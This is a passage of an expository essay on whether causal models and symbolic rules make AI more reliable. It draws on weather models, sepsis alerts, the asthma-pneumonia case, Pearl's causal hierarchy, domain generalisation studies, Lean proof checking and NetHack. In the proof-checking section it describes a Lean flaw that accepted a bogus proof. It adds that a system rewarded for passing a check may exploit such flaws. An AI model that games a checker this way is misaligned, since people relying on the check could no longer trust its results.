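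NeuralGCM is still limited by its training data, despite its explicit equations. *Hierarchical Testing of a Hybrid Machine Learning-Physics Global Atmosphere Model* (2026) describes an earlier test in which researchers warmed the whole ocean in simulation. NeuralGCM responded plausibly to 1 or 2 degrees of warming, but at 4 degrees its response departed from what physics predicts, probably because its neural networks had to extrapolate even though the equations around them did not. In *Constructing Extreme Heatwave Storylines with Differentiable Climate Models* (2025), NeuralGCM forecast the extreme 2021 Pacific Northwest heatwave up to six days ahead but missed it at ten days, a range at which any forecast is uncertain.

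A project called AIMIP now gives such models a common climate test. According to *AIMIP Phase 1* (2026), the project builds on hybrids like NeuralGCM and other AI climate models such as ACE2. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) summarises the first results. Several models reproduced the main features of the atmosphere since 1979, but some underestimated the warming trend, and the models gave different results for a uniformly warmer ocean.

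The review of extreme weather finds that hybrids give some of the largest and most consistent gains in everyday forecasting. Many of these hybrids are simpler than NeuralGCM and use machine learning to correct the output of a physics-based model. These gains are a good reason to combine the two, but GenCast and FGN show that a model can produce excellent forecasts without built-in physical equations. Repeating the cyclone experiment with NeuralGCM would show more directly whether such equations help with unseen storms.

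### Which conditions go with success

| | Sepsis alerts | Eye screening | Weather forecasting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth of task | A condition with many causes, in any adult patient | One disease, in people with diabetes | Many variables, over the whole globe |
| Feedback | Within hours or days, but affected by treatment | Experts can grade the retina at the time | Within days, and unaffected by the forecast |
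| Frequency of the event | 2–7% of hospital visits | 24% of trial participants | Records are rare in one place but numerous worldwide |
| Fallback | Staff check the patient | Specialist referral and yearly screening | Physics-based models and human forecasters |

Whether a system has causal or symbolic parts is a poor guide to how well it works. Epic's first sepsis model and the weather model FGN both lack them, but Epic's model did little better than guessing at many hospitals, while FGN competes with the best physics-based forecasts. Reliable feedback is a better guide. A weather model can learn from millions of outcomes that no forecast has altered, whereas the record of who had sepsis depends partly on what doctors ordered. The speed of feedback seems to matter less, since hospitals learn of sepsis within days. The breadth of the task is also a weaker guide than one might expect, because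 weather forecasting is the broadest of these tasks and has some of the best results.

Much of the difference between the two medical systems comes from how common the condition is that each one detects. If the eye program screened for a disease as rare as sepsis was at Emory, only about 25 percent of its positive results would be right, the same share as for Epic's model. It would still find far more of the cases than Epic's model does.

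A fallback makes errors less harmful without making them rarer, so it mostly determines how much a system may do alone. Three fields are too few to separate the effects of these conditions, and the fields also differ in other ways, such as measurement quality. The cyclone experiment also suggests that good feedback is not enough when there are no similar past events to learn from. FourCastNet gave no sign that its forecasts for those storms were wrong, but a forecaster who also had a physics-based forecast could have seen that the two disagreed.

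## Would causal models make AI more reliable?

Physics-based weather models are the clearest case of explicit causal models in daily high-stakes use. Forecasters can rely on them because physicists worked out the equations for how air and heat move long before there were computers to run them. Nobody has similar equations for predicting who will survive pneumonia, so medical software usually learns from past patients' records. Pearl objects that such records alone, however many there are, do not show what would happen if doctors acted differently.

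### Pneumonia patients with asthma

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large research project from the mid-1990s that trained models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those patients and treat the rest at home. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. But a program that learned explicit rules produced the rule that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying.

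The rule described the records correctly. Doctors usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died at a lower rate than other patients. A hospital that used the prediction to keep them at home would have taken away the care that made their death rate low. Epic's first sepsis model had a similar problem with antibiotic orders, which also reflected what doctors had already done.

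The team assumed that the networks had also learned that asthma lowers risk. It could have corrected this pattern, for example by retraining without the asthma patients, but it had no good way to look for others like it. For instance, pregnant women might also have received prompt treatment and so appeared to be at lower risk than they were. The team therefore chose logistic regression, which had learned the same asthma pattern, but through a single weight that a person could find and change.

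Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the records of 14,199 of these patients, 1,542 of whom had died. They trained a more accurate kind of readable model on 9,847 of the patients and tested it on the rest. The model has a separate risk curve for each input, plus a few terms for pairs of inputs. Its AUC was 0.857, slightly better than the 0.846 of a much less readable method. Asthma again appeared to be protective, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, probably for the same reason. The model cannot confirm that explanation because none of its 46 inputs records the treatment patients received.

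This is a good example of pattern learning that could have killed people, but it gives little support to symbolic components as such, because the mistake was itself an explicit logical rule, learned by a program. Doctors caught the mistake because they could read the rule and knew enough about hospitals to see what was wrong with it.

### The same case with invented numbers

Suppose a hospital has records of 10,000 pneumonia patients, of whom 1,000 have asthma.

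| | With asthma | Without asthma |
|---|---|---|
| Share sent to intensive care | 95% | 10% |
| Death rate in intensive care | 6% | 4% |
| Death rate without intensive care | 30% | 12% |
| Observed death rate | 7.2% | 11.2% |

The last row is a weighted average of the two rows above it, so for patients with asthma it is 0.95 × 6 + 0.05 × 30 = 7.2 percent. A model that learns only from asthma and deaths will rank these patients as the safer group. The rates that matter for deciding whom to send home are 30 and 12 percent. Deleting asthma from the model's inputs would not solve the problem, because the model would then give everybody the average risk of 10.8 percent.

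The 7.2 percent is still the right answer for an insurer who wants to know how many patients will die under present care. In *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) also considers the real model correct for insurers, but in need of repair before doctors use it to choose treatments.

An ordinary learned model could also have found the 30 percent death rate if its inputs had included the treatment. But the estimate is imprecise, because only 50 of the patients with asthma went without intensive care. Fifteen of them died, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 19 to 44 percent. If doctors had sent every patient with asthma to intensive care, the records would not show how many would have died without it, and adding more patients treated the same way would not help.

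### Seeing, doing and imagining

Pearl sorts questions about cause and effect into three levels, which *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) labels seeing, doing and imagining. "How often do patients with asthma die?" is a question about seeing. It is written P(death | asthma), and the answer is 7.2 percent. "How often would they die if doctors kept them out of intensive care?" is a question about doing. It is written P(death | do(no intensive care), asthma), and the answer is 30 percent. A question about imagining concerns something that did not happen, such as whether a patient who survived in intensive care would have died without it.

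A structural causal model can answer all three. It has one equation for each variable, which gives the variable's value from its direct causes and from chance:

asthma ← f₁(u₁)
care ← f₂(asthma, u₂)
death ← f₃(asthma, care, u₃)

Each u stands for everything the model leaves out. The do-operator replaces one equation and leaves the others unchanged. Calculating the effect of do(no intensive care) means deleting the second line and setting care to "none" for every patient. This differs from looking up the patients who did not receive intensive care, because doctors chose those patients and hardly any of them had asthma.

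The probabilities follow from the equations. Write a for asthma, c for care and d for death. In the records, the probability of any combination is P(a)·P(c | a)·P(d | a, c). When somebody sets the care by decision, the middle factor drops out, and adding up over patients with and without asthma gives the adjustment formula:

P(d | do(c)) = Σₐ P(d | a, c)·P(a)

If nobody received intensive care, the death rate would be 0.1 × 30 + 0.9 × 12 = 13.8 percent, and if everybody did, it would be 0.1 × 6 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.2 percent. In the raw records, 12.1 percent of patients who did not receive intensive care died, compared with 5.0 percent of those who did. This difference of 7.1 percentage points understates the true benefit of 9.6 points because half of the patients in intensive care have asthma.

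The formula is correct only if nothing besides asthma influences both the care and the outcome. In practice, doctors also send sicker patients to intensive care, and if the records do not show how sick each patient was, the formula gives a wrong answer without warning. Somebody therefore has to know which variables to adjust for.

Even a perfect clinical trial cannot fully answer questions about imagining, the third level, such as how many surviving patients would have died without treatment. Suppose a trial confirms that intensive care lowers the death rate among patients with asthma from 30 to 6 percent. If intensive care never kills anyone who would otherwise have lived, it saves 24 patients in 100, so 24 of the 94 survivors (26 percent) would have died without it. But if the 6 who die in intensive care would all have survived without it, then 30 of the 94 survivors (32 percent) would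 have died without it. The trial's results are consistent with both figures. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) notes that each level needs stricter assumptions than the one below. Waymo's reconstructions of fatal crashes try to answer a question on the third level.

### What the causal hierarchy theorem rules out

The causal hierarchy theorem makes Pearl's objection precise. As *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) states it, answers on a lower level almost never determine all the answers on a higher one. Here "almost never" means that exceptions exist, but a causal model chosen at random has zero probability of being one.

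Suppose the hospital's records had only two columns, one for intensive care and one for death. The same records could come from a hospital where doctors assign intensive care at random and it lowers the death rate by 7.1 percentage points, or from one where asthma affects both who gets intensive care and who dies, and the true benefit is 9.6 points. No analysis of the two columns can tell these hospitals apart. A more powerful neural network does not help, according to *The Causal-Neural Connection* (2021), because many different neural models fit the same data equally well.

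Under the theorem, observation can still narrow the possibilities when it cannot settle the answer. In the two-column records, the death rate if nobody received intensive care must lie between 9.9 and 28.4 percent. The lower figure assumes that everyone now in intensive care would have survived without it, and the higher figure assumes that all of them would have died. Experiments can answer questions about doing, and so can observations combined with a correct assumption, such as "doctors considered nothing but asthma". The theorem does not rule out a neural network containing a causal model, but it does imply that passive data alone will rarely be enough to find the right one.

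### A proof that robust systems need causal knowledge

A program that labels X-rays does not have to predict the effects of treatment, so it is less obvious that it needs causal knowledge. Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that any decision-maker needs such knowledge to cope with a wide enough range of distribution shifts.

In their proof, an agent observes some facts and makes a decision, and a known formula scores that decision. The agent's regret is how far its average score falls below the best possible one. The shifts are changes to variables in the agent's surroundings, such as fixing one at a certain value, and mixtures of such changes. The agent knows which shift has happened but cannot retrain. If its regret is zero under every such shift, an observer can work out from its decisions alone which variables cause which, and with what probabilities.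 If the regret is small, the observer gets an approximate causal model, with an error roughly proportional to the regret.

The asthma numbers illustrate the idea behind the proof. Suppose an agent must label patients at a hospital without intensive care as high or low risk. It cannot see who has asthma but knows that a share q of them do. Missing a death is four times as bad as a false alarm, so "high risk" is the better label once the death rate passes 20 percent. If 30 percent of patients with asthma and 12 percent of the others die, the overall death rate in percent is 30q + 12(1 − q), which reaches 20 when q is 4/9, or about 44 percent. An agent without regret must switch labels at exactly that point, and anyone who sees the switch learns one equation about the two death rates. Other shifts supply more equations, until only one causal model fits them all. An agent that relied on the observed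 rates of 7.2 and 11.2 percent would never switch, because both are below 20 percent.

An agent has "learned a causal model" in this sense if its decisions contain the same information as the model. It does not need to store a graph or a list of equations, and the proof holds for any architecture and any training method. The theorem therefore supports the view that robust systems need causal knowledge, but not the view that engineers must build it in as a separate component. It also does not guarantee that training will succeed, because no learning method can reach this level of robustness if the training data do not determine the causal structure.

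The theorem's condition is very demanding because the agent must do well under changes to every variable that affects the outcome, including those it never observes. A program that reads chest X-rays has to cope with new scanners and new kinds of patient, but not with changes in how pneumonia affects the lungs. Richens and Everitt expect a system that is robust to fewer shifts to have learned only part of the causal model, but the theorem does not establish how much of the model a safe medical program needs.

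The proof assumes that the agent is told what has changed. This assumption makes the result stronger, because coping with unannounced changes is at least as hard. A more serious restriction is that the agent's decision must not affect the events that determine its score. This holds for labelling an X-ray but not for choosing a treatment or driving, where braking affects what the car behind does. Richens and Everitt believe the proof can be extended to such tasks, and *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a paper titled *Agents robust to distribution shifts learn causal world models even under mediation*.

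Richens and Everitt also suggest that engineers could extract a readable causal model from a capable system by studying its decisions. They tried this in 1,000 simulated environments, each with two hidden yes-or-no variables, and the reconstruction became more accurate as the regret fell. The method's use in safety work is limited because it relies on the system being robust to many shifts, and engineers are usually still trying to find out whether it is.

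### Do causal training methods work better in practice?

If causal knowledge helps with distribution shift, training methods designed to find it should produce models that do better in new places. These methods usually assume that the way causes produce an outcome stays the same when other things change, so the probability of an outcome given its direct causes should be the same at every hospital, while other correlations may vary. The best-known method is invariant risk minimisation (IRM), in which a network learns features for which the same final classifier works best in every training environment. In the earlier scanner example, IRM should make the network ignore the scanner mark and use the lung finding, which is equally accurate at both hospitals.

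Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built a test bed called DomainBed for *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) and used it to compare IRM and seven other special methods with ordinary training. They used seven collections of images, each divided into domains such as photographs and sketches. In each test they trained on all but one domain and tested on the one left out, and they trained 45,900 networks in all. Ordinary training performed as well as the best methods. On four collections, its average accuracy was 0.8 to 2.0 points higher than the best published result, though part of that gain probably came from using a larger network than most earlier researchers had.

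DomainBed tested the causal idea rather indirectly. In six of its seven collections, the pictures look different in the hidden domain but probably show the same relation between image and label. The exception is Colored MNIST, a set of coloured handwritten digits split into three domains. Colour usually goes with the right label in two of them, and this connection is reversed in the third. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) reports that the standard algorithms it tested did badly in the reversed domain while remaining accurate in the other two. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) points out that the evaluation rules do not deal explicitly with pretrained networks, which may already have seen pictures like those in the hidden domain.

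In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) tested the idea on tables of data about people, where causes are easier to identify. They took 16 prediction tasks from health, employment, education and politics, and sorted the features by their causal relation to the outcome. For a diabetes diagnosis, for example, they counted education, former smoking, sex and marital status as clear causes. They classed obesity and diet as "arguably causal" because a diagnosis can also change how people live. They counted high blood pressure as a consequence.

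In all 16 tasks, the models that used every feature were the most accurate, within the margin of error, in both the original and new domains. Their accuracy usually fell no more in new domains than that of the models limited to causes, and in seven tasks it fell significantly less. Even adding consequences of the outcome to the causes improved accuracy in new domains. On the eight tasks where the researchers could run them, IRM and four other causal training methods did no better than ordinary training on the arguably causal features.

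The models limited to clear causes used very few features. Nastl and Hardt kept 5 of 7,491 features in two tasks based on intensive-care records, and 5 of 40 for sepsis. In seven of the 16 tasks, these models did little more than predict the most common answer. The broader set of arguably causal features is a fairer test. Models using it performed much closer to those using all the features, but did not outperform them in any task.

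### Why the causal methods lost

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, looked again at three of these tasks. Many of the features classified as causal had the relations to the outcome that changed most between domains, while many of the other features were stable. Either the classification was wrong or hidden variables were interfering. The researchers also point out that symptoms are consequences of an illness, so a doctor who used only causes would throw away important information. The same is true of radiology, where the signs of a tumour in an image are effects of the disease.

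Machlanski and colleagues then tested a simple artificial case. The outcome is y = a·x + s·(b·r) + noise, where x is the causal feature, r is the other features and s is the strength of the connection between r and y. Training uses s = 1. If the noise and b·r each have variance 1 and are independent of x, the average squared error in a new place is 1 + (1 − s)² for a model that uses all the features and 1 + s² for a model that uses only x.

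| Strength of the connection in the new place | Error using all features | Error using the causal feature |
|---|---|---|
| s = 1 (unchanged) | 1 | 2 |
| s = 0.5 (halved) | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| s = 0 (gone) | 2 | 1 |
| s = −1 (reversed) | 5 | 2 |

Using only the cause works better once the other connections have lost more than half of their strength. The paper's own simulations cover the first and last rows and give the same order. Nastl and Hardt also found in artificial data that causal features did best only after a strong shift, so the two papers' results are closer than their conclusions suggest. The shifts in most everyday data are apparently too mild for causal features to do best.

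In *When Shift Happens*, Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) blame hidden variables that influence both the features and the outcome. Whether a household receives food stamps, for example, depends on eligibility rules that differ between American states. If the data omit the rules, even the relation between the outcome and its causes changes from state to state, and extra features can help by indicating which rules apply. Reddy and colleagues prove that a good predictor then has to learn relationships specific to each environment, which is close to the opposite of what IRM aims for. In *When Shifts Happen*, a conference talk on the same work, they report that an ordinary network was 80.9 percent accurate in new domains, compared with 65.5 percent for IRM.

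Causal knowledge can still help under the right conditions. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) considers a developer who has plenty of data from one place, a few labelled examples from another, and a list of feature sets that might be stable. If the models built on those sets differ in error by Δ in the new place, the developer needs on the order of 1/Δ examples from there to pick the best one. With fewer, no algorithm can reliably benefit from the list. With enough, and a good feature set on the list, a model with 50 features might need around 50 new examples instead of 5,000 to get within 0.01 of the lowest possible error, ignoring constant factors. The proofs cover only linear models, but the finding that large shifts make the models easier to tell apart fits the other evidence.

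The asthma case involves a shift of this size. Sending patients home reverses the link between asthma and survival, from 4 points safer to 18 points more dangerous in the invented numbers. Nastl and Hardt themselves name pneumonia deaths outside hospital as a task where causal methods may be useful. But choosing only causal features would not have helped, because asthma really is a cause of death from pneumonia and would have stayed in the model with the wrong sign. The model lacked the information that doctors treated these patients differently and that the new policy would end this. A causal model can represent both facts, but somebody has to notice that treatment belongs in it.

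### Causal questions for language models

Language models might supply some of this knowledge, because they learn from text that includes experimental results and people's explanations of them. The causal hierarchy theorem does not rule out a model learning from medical writing that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. Richens and Everitt wrote in 2024 that large models had reached state-of-the-art accuracy on causal reasoning benchmarks, but that researchers disagreed about how the models did it and whether it was real causal reasoning.

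Richens and Everitt also describe an experiment with a smaller network of the same type, trained only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The network formed an internal record of the board. When researchers altered that record, the network's predictions changed to match, even for positions unlike any in its training data. This is good evidence that a network can acquire something like a causal model just by learning to predict, although Othello, unlike a hospital, has a few fixed rules and no hidden variables.

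High scores on causal benchmarks are hard to interpret because a model can answer many of the questions, such as whether smoking causes cancer, from memory. A better test would give the model the asthma table with nonsense words in place of the medical terms, state which variable influences which, and ask for the death rate if nobody received the treatment. The answer is 13.8 percent if the condition influences who gets the treatment, but 12.1 percent if the treatment influences who has the condition, because adjusting for the condition is then a mistake. The numbers are the same in both versions, so a model can get both right only by using the information about causes.

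## What do symbolic rules and programs add?

A short program could solve both versions of the asthma puzzle without error if someone first specified which variable influences which. Symbolic components generally apply a rule exactly, whatever the values, but something else has to supply the right inputs. In a hybrid system, a neural network often supplies them, so a rule's usefulness depends on where it is placed in the system.

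### Four ways to combine rules with learning

In the first arrangement, a neural network identifies objects and a symbolic program applies rules to them. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* describes a system by the AI researcher Jiayuan Mao that answers questions about pictures of simple objects. To answer "Is the rubber object behind the green object?", the network recognises the objects and the program works out how they are related. Mao says that a purely neural system needs 700,000 training examples to reach 99 percent accuracy on this task, while hers needs a tenth as many and reaches 92 percent with a hundredth. Needing fewer examples would be most useful where they are scarce, as with rare diseases, but shadows on a chest X-ray are much harder to turn into a list of objects than coloured blocks are.

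In the second, a learned model writes something that a program then runs or checks. The Program-Aided Language model, for instance, turns a word problem into Python code, runs the code and puts the result back into words. Running the code guarantees only that the computer follows the program, but the program may not fit the problem. A proof checker is stricter, because it rejects anything that fails to prove the stated theorem.

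The third arrangement uses rules during training. Logic tensor networks give each statement a truth value between 0 and 1, so that the training program can measure how badly a network breaks a rule such as "if there is a stop sign, the car stops". One common formula for the truth of an if-then rule is min(1, 1 − a + b), where a is the truth of the condition and b the truth of the conclusion. If the network gives 0.9 to the sign and 0.3 to stopping, the rule's truth value is 0.4, and the loss can include the shortfall of 0.6. Training then raises b, as intended, or lowers a, which makes the network less sure that it sees a sign. After training, the car has no explicit rule to apply, and the network may not follow the rule in an unfamiliar scene.

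In the fourth, an explicit rule blocks or replaces the actions a learned agent proposes. Mobileye's formula for a safe following distance can work this way, and so did the emergency-braking rule that reduced at-fault collisions in simulated driving.

### What a stop-sign rule guarantees

Suppose a car's software contains this rule: for every object x, if x is a stop sign facing the car and the car has not yet stopped for it, stop at the line. Because x is a variable, the rule covers signs in towns where the car has never driven. An engineer could prove that the braking program follows the rule whenever a stop sign appears in the list of detected objects.

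If the detector misses 1 percent of stop signs, the rule does not fire in those cases, and the proof does not cover them. Even with no error in the rule, a fleet that passes a million stop signs could drive through 10,000 of them.

The rule can still be worth having. Suppose that without it, a learned planner ignores a share k of the signs the detector reports. The car then fails to stop at 0.01 + 0.99k of all signs, compared with 0.01 with the rule.

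| Detected signs that the planner ignores | Failures without the rule | Failures with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.95% | 1% |
| 1% | 1.99% | 1% |
| 0.01% | 1.01% | 1% |

The rule prevents most of the failures when the planner is careless but hardly any when the planner is good. With a good planner, further progress has to come from better perception.

The average of 1 percent can also mask the cases that worry Marcus. If one sign in a hundred is partly hidden, and the detector misses half of those but only 0.5 percent of the rest, its overall miss rate is still about 1 percent, but half of the misses come from the partly hidden signs. The rule also would not have helped with the hand-held sign in Marcus's 2022 essay, because the car did not recognise the sign.

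Rules are easier to apply when their inputs are already symbols. Hospital software that warns about drug interactions, for example, gets the drug names from the patient's record rather than having to recognise them in a picture. It can still miss an interaction if the record omits a medicine that the patient bought elsewhere.

### Why proof checking works better

Mathematics suits hybrids even better. In Lean, a programming language for proofs, a theorem is stated precisely in code, and the checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier results.

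Google DeepMind built AlphaProof around this checker, as Hubert, Mehta and colleagues describe in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (2025). A neural network reads the current state of a proof, suggests next steps and estimates how much work remains. A search program tries the promising steps in Lean and continues from the valid ones. The network learned from its own attempts to prove or disprove about 80 million formal statements, which another learned model had translated from about a million maths problems written in ordinary language. Even a bad translation was useful for training, because it was still an exact statement that AlphaProof could try to prove or disprove.

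For the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, experts translated the problems by hand. AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, taking two to three days on each, and a related system solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 of 42 points, one point short of a gold medal.

A network that is usually wrong can still produce trustworthy proofs, because the checker rejects invalid ones and the system can try again. If one attempt in 100 succeeds and the attempts are independent, 300 attempts have a 95 percent chance of producing a valid proof (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). Driving doesn't allow this kind of retrying, because a car that has run a stop sign can't undo it.

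Results have improved quickly since then. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that two systems solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam competition for undergraduates. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes how, in January 2026, a system called Aristotle turned an informal argument by GPT-5.2 Pro into a checked proof of an open problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The largest example so far is a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Mathematicians had already proved the theorem, but no computer had checked a proof of it from beginning to end. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that its model Claude wrote such a proof in 11 days, with 13 million lines of Lean and 29,500 intermediate theorems. Hardly anyone could read the whole proof, so confidence in it depends almost entirely on the checker.

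The checker is also software and can have bugs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a flaw that made Lean accept a short, bogus proof of the same theorem. The flaw affected all stable versions up to 4.33.1, and Lean's developers have since fixed it. The flaw does not mean that Claude's proof is wrong, and rechecking it in a corrected version would show whether it depended on the flaw. But a learned system rewarded for passing a check may find such flaws without anyone intending it to.

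The formal statement can also be wrong. In *h1*, Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) ran a language model on a public collection of formal conjectures, and it produced short disproofs of several. One was of the Poincaré conjecture, which mathematicians have proved true. The Lean translation had left out a hypothesis, so the disproof was valid but of the wrong statement. A bad translation causes the same kind of error here as a missed sign does in driving. The translation problem would be far worse in medicine, because nobody has written a complete formal definition of safe treatment that a program could use to check a doctor's plan.

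Checking a proof also shows only that the proof is valid. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that its model Astra had solved ten long-standing problems, and Quartz (2026) reports that the accompanying Lean proofs contained no unproved steps. According to Scientific American, experts then found that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them.

### Symbolic programs and hybrids in games and robotics

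The best-known contest between symbolic and neural AI was the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge. NetHack is a dungeon game with hundreds of kinds of monsters and objects. Every game has a new dungeon, and the character's death ends the game. *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty et al., 2022) reports that hand-written symbolic programs took the first three places. The best one's median score was nearly three times that of the neural track's winner.

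The winning program, AutoAscend, switched between strategies that its programmers had written. It stopped exploring to fight when a monster appeared, and interrupted fights for emergency healing. When its hero was hungry, it first had the hero eat fresh corpses that were safe, then food it had stored. The hero prayed only when fainting, at most once every 500 turns.

The result supports Marcus less than it first appears to, because the winner of the neural track was a hybrid. It used a trained network for fighting and hand-written rules for everything else, and it lost to programs with no network at all. The contest also largely tested who could use existing knowledge of the game. Programmers could write down what experienced players know, while researchers had no good way to give that knowledge to a network that learned by trial and error. Even the overall winner's median score of 5,300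 was only just above beginner level, and no entry came close to finishing the game.

Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus (2023), in *NetHack is Hard to Hack*, later used AutoAscend to generate example games and trained networks on them. The networks did much better than earlier neural players, but making them larger was not enough to match the best symbolic programs. Language models have since changed the comparison because they can learn from what people have written about the game. *PRO-LONG* (2026) reports that a coding agent did significantly better on NetHack with a searchable log of its earlier play. The log is a simple explicit component, but it contains no human strategy for the game.

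A 2026 robot experiment supports hybrids more clearly. Marcus describes this Tufts University study in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*. It used the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack one piece at a time without putting a larger piece on a smaller one. With three blocks, a hybrid with a symbolic planner succeeded in 95 percent of trials, compared with 34 percent for the best purely learned robot model. With four blocks, a version new to the hybrid, it succeeded in 78 percent of trials and the learned models failed completely. The hybrid also used far less energy.

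The four-block result matters more because it tests a case outside the training data. Even with a correct plan, the robot can fail to see or grip the blocks. The shortest solution takes 7 moves with three blocks and 15 with four. If every move were equally reliable and nothing else caused failures, success would have fallen from 95 percent to about 90 percent (0.95 to the power 15/7). Success fell further than that, so the larger puzzle probably caused some other difficulty as well. Marcus notes that the hybrid was purpose-built. Symbolic planning is especially suited to a puzzle with fixed rules and a known goal, which are less clearly defined at a busy junction.

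### The cost of writing rules

Rule-based systems have long worked well on the cases their designers thought of and badly on others. The expert systems of the 1980s depended on specialists to state what they knew, and somebody had to revise the rules whenever that knowledge changed. The most ambitious attempt to write down knowledge is Cyc, which the computer scientist Doug Lenat began in 1984 to capture common sense. It now contains more than 25 million statements. One of its rules of thumb is that people love their children. This is usually true, but a program that reasons from it will sometimes be wrong about a family. In the Scientific American article, the MIT roboticist Leslie Kaelbling calls turning common sense into mathematics "almost surely a bad idea", although she uses symbolic methods where they help.

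Rules also become harder to maintain as their number grows, because each new rule may conflict with any existing one. A hundred rules form 4,950 pairs, and a thousand form 499,500. Most pairs never interact, but engineers have to find those that do. For example, Waymo's cars passed stopped school buses because one sensible instruction overrode another.

Language models could reduce the cost by writing the rules. In an early attempt, Marcus and Lenat had GPT-3 translate a sentence about touching a blue object into Cyc's language. The result looked right at first, but it implied that the date was doing the touching. GPT-3 is now very old, and the 13 million lines of Lean suggest that current models make far fewer such mistakes. However, Lean can reject an invalid proof, while no program can reliably detect that a well-formed rule about patients or traffic is false.

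### Sutton's bitter lesson

The computer scientist Richard Sutton thinks building human knowledge into AI is the wrong strategy altogether. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) describes a pattern in 70 years of AI research. Researchers put their own understanding of a problem into a program, which helps at first. Progress then levels off, and a more general method that can use more computing power overtakes the program. Researchers tend to plan as if the amount of computing power available were fixed, even though computing keeps getting cheaper.

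His first example is chess. The computer that beat the world champion in 1997 relied on massive search, which dismayed researchers who had tried to program human understanding of the game. About 20 years later, search also succeeded in Go, this time combined with learning from self-play. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract. In vision, deep learning replaced hand-designed ways of finding edges and shapes.

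The history is a strong argument against writing rules for what a stop sign looks like, but a much weaker one against a rule for what to do there. Drivers must stop because the law requires it, and more computing will not find a better answer. The methods Sutton says succeeded also include search, which in chess means applying the exact rules of the game to explicit positions. The knowledge that failed was human advice about how to play. Sutton also accepts that built-in knowledge always helps in the short term, which may be what matters to a hospital buying software this year. But he has not softened his view, and told Nature in 2025 that adding a manually crafted symbolic element is "probably a mistake".

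Moalla and colleagues tested his argument on theorem proving. Other teams had built elaborate procedures that made language models plan a proof, divide it into smaller results and pass these to separate provers. The h1 program leaves such decisions to the model. The model edits a Lean file and receives any errors after each change. If the checker rejects the finished proof, the model summarizes what it has learned and continues.

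With the same language models, this simple loop usually matched or beat the elaborate systems, often at lower cost. It solved 670 of 672 past Putnam problems and all six from the 2026 Olympiad. In direct comparisons on 707 problems, the elaborate systems solved only two that h1 did not. Some of the models may have seen solutions in training, but that is unlikely for the Olympiad problems, which were newer than the model that solved them most cheaply.

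The result may not extend to very large projects. h1 works on a single file, while the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem needed a platform to track which theorems depended on which. DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026) reports that earlier attempts without the platform failed because the AI agents lost track of these dependencies and duplicated work. This is weaker evidence than the h1 experiments because DAPLab is describing its own platform and reports no controlled comparison.

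### Do code tools vindicate hybrid AI?

Marcus (2025), in *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, argued that the leading laboratories had adopted his approach without admitting it, because their models did better when they could run code. His main evidence was the score of xAI's Grok 4 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult academic questions. According to Scientific American, the model scored 25.4 percent alone and 38.6 percent with tools. But those tools included web search as well as code, so the gain does not show how much running programs contributed.

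Marcus's claim is fair as a point about the field's history. He quotes Hinton saying in 2018 that recent progress had come from data, "not from people putting programs inside". Products now do run programs and benefit from it. Marcus also wants more research money to go to hybrids.

If a chatbot that can call Python is enough to prove Marcus right, his claim gives hospitals and carmakers no reason to ask for anything more.

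Critics can reply that the learned model still has to work out what program to write, which is the hard part. Marcus cites experiments in which language models failed at the Tower of Hanoi with eight rings but did much better when they could write code. The shortest solution has 2⁸ − 1 = 255 moves, which a few lines of Python can print. But the model first had to understand the puzzle, choose a method and write those lines. If it had misread the rules, the code would have printed the wrong moves. Marcus accepts much of this. He writes that the code still comes from a system "highly dependent on similarity to training examples", and that a hybrid design is probably "necessary but not sufficient" for human-like intelligence. Access to code therefore does not solve the problem of outliers by itself.

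The tools still matter. When Moalla and colleagues took away h1's tools for searching the library, looking up definitions and testing fragments of a proof, it solved 49 of 100 Putnam problems instead of 69. Restoring any one search tool, or the tool for testing fragments, recovered most of the loss. Every version kept the checker. Without it, somebody would have had to read every proof. Although finding a proof depends mostly on the model, the main reason to trust the proof is that the checker accepted it. Marcus's argument is strongest on the question of trust, but it applies only where people can state exactly what counts as correct.

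Researchers can still test whether a system handles unusual cases more reliably with an explicit component than without one, or than with a second network trained to do the same job. The h1 experiments show what happens without search tools, but they do not try a network in their place, and proving theorems is not a safety task. For the stop-sign rule, a company could start by counting how often its planner ignores signs that the detector has reported, since those are the only failures the rule can prevent.

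## Can larger learned models acquire the missing abilities by training alone?

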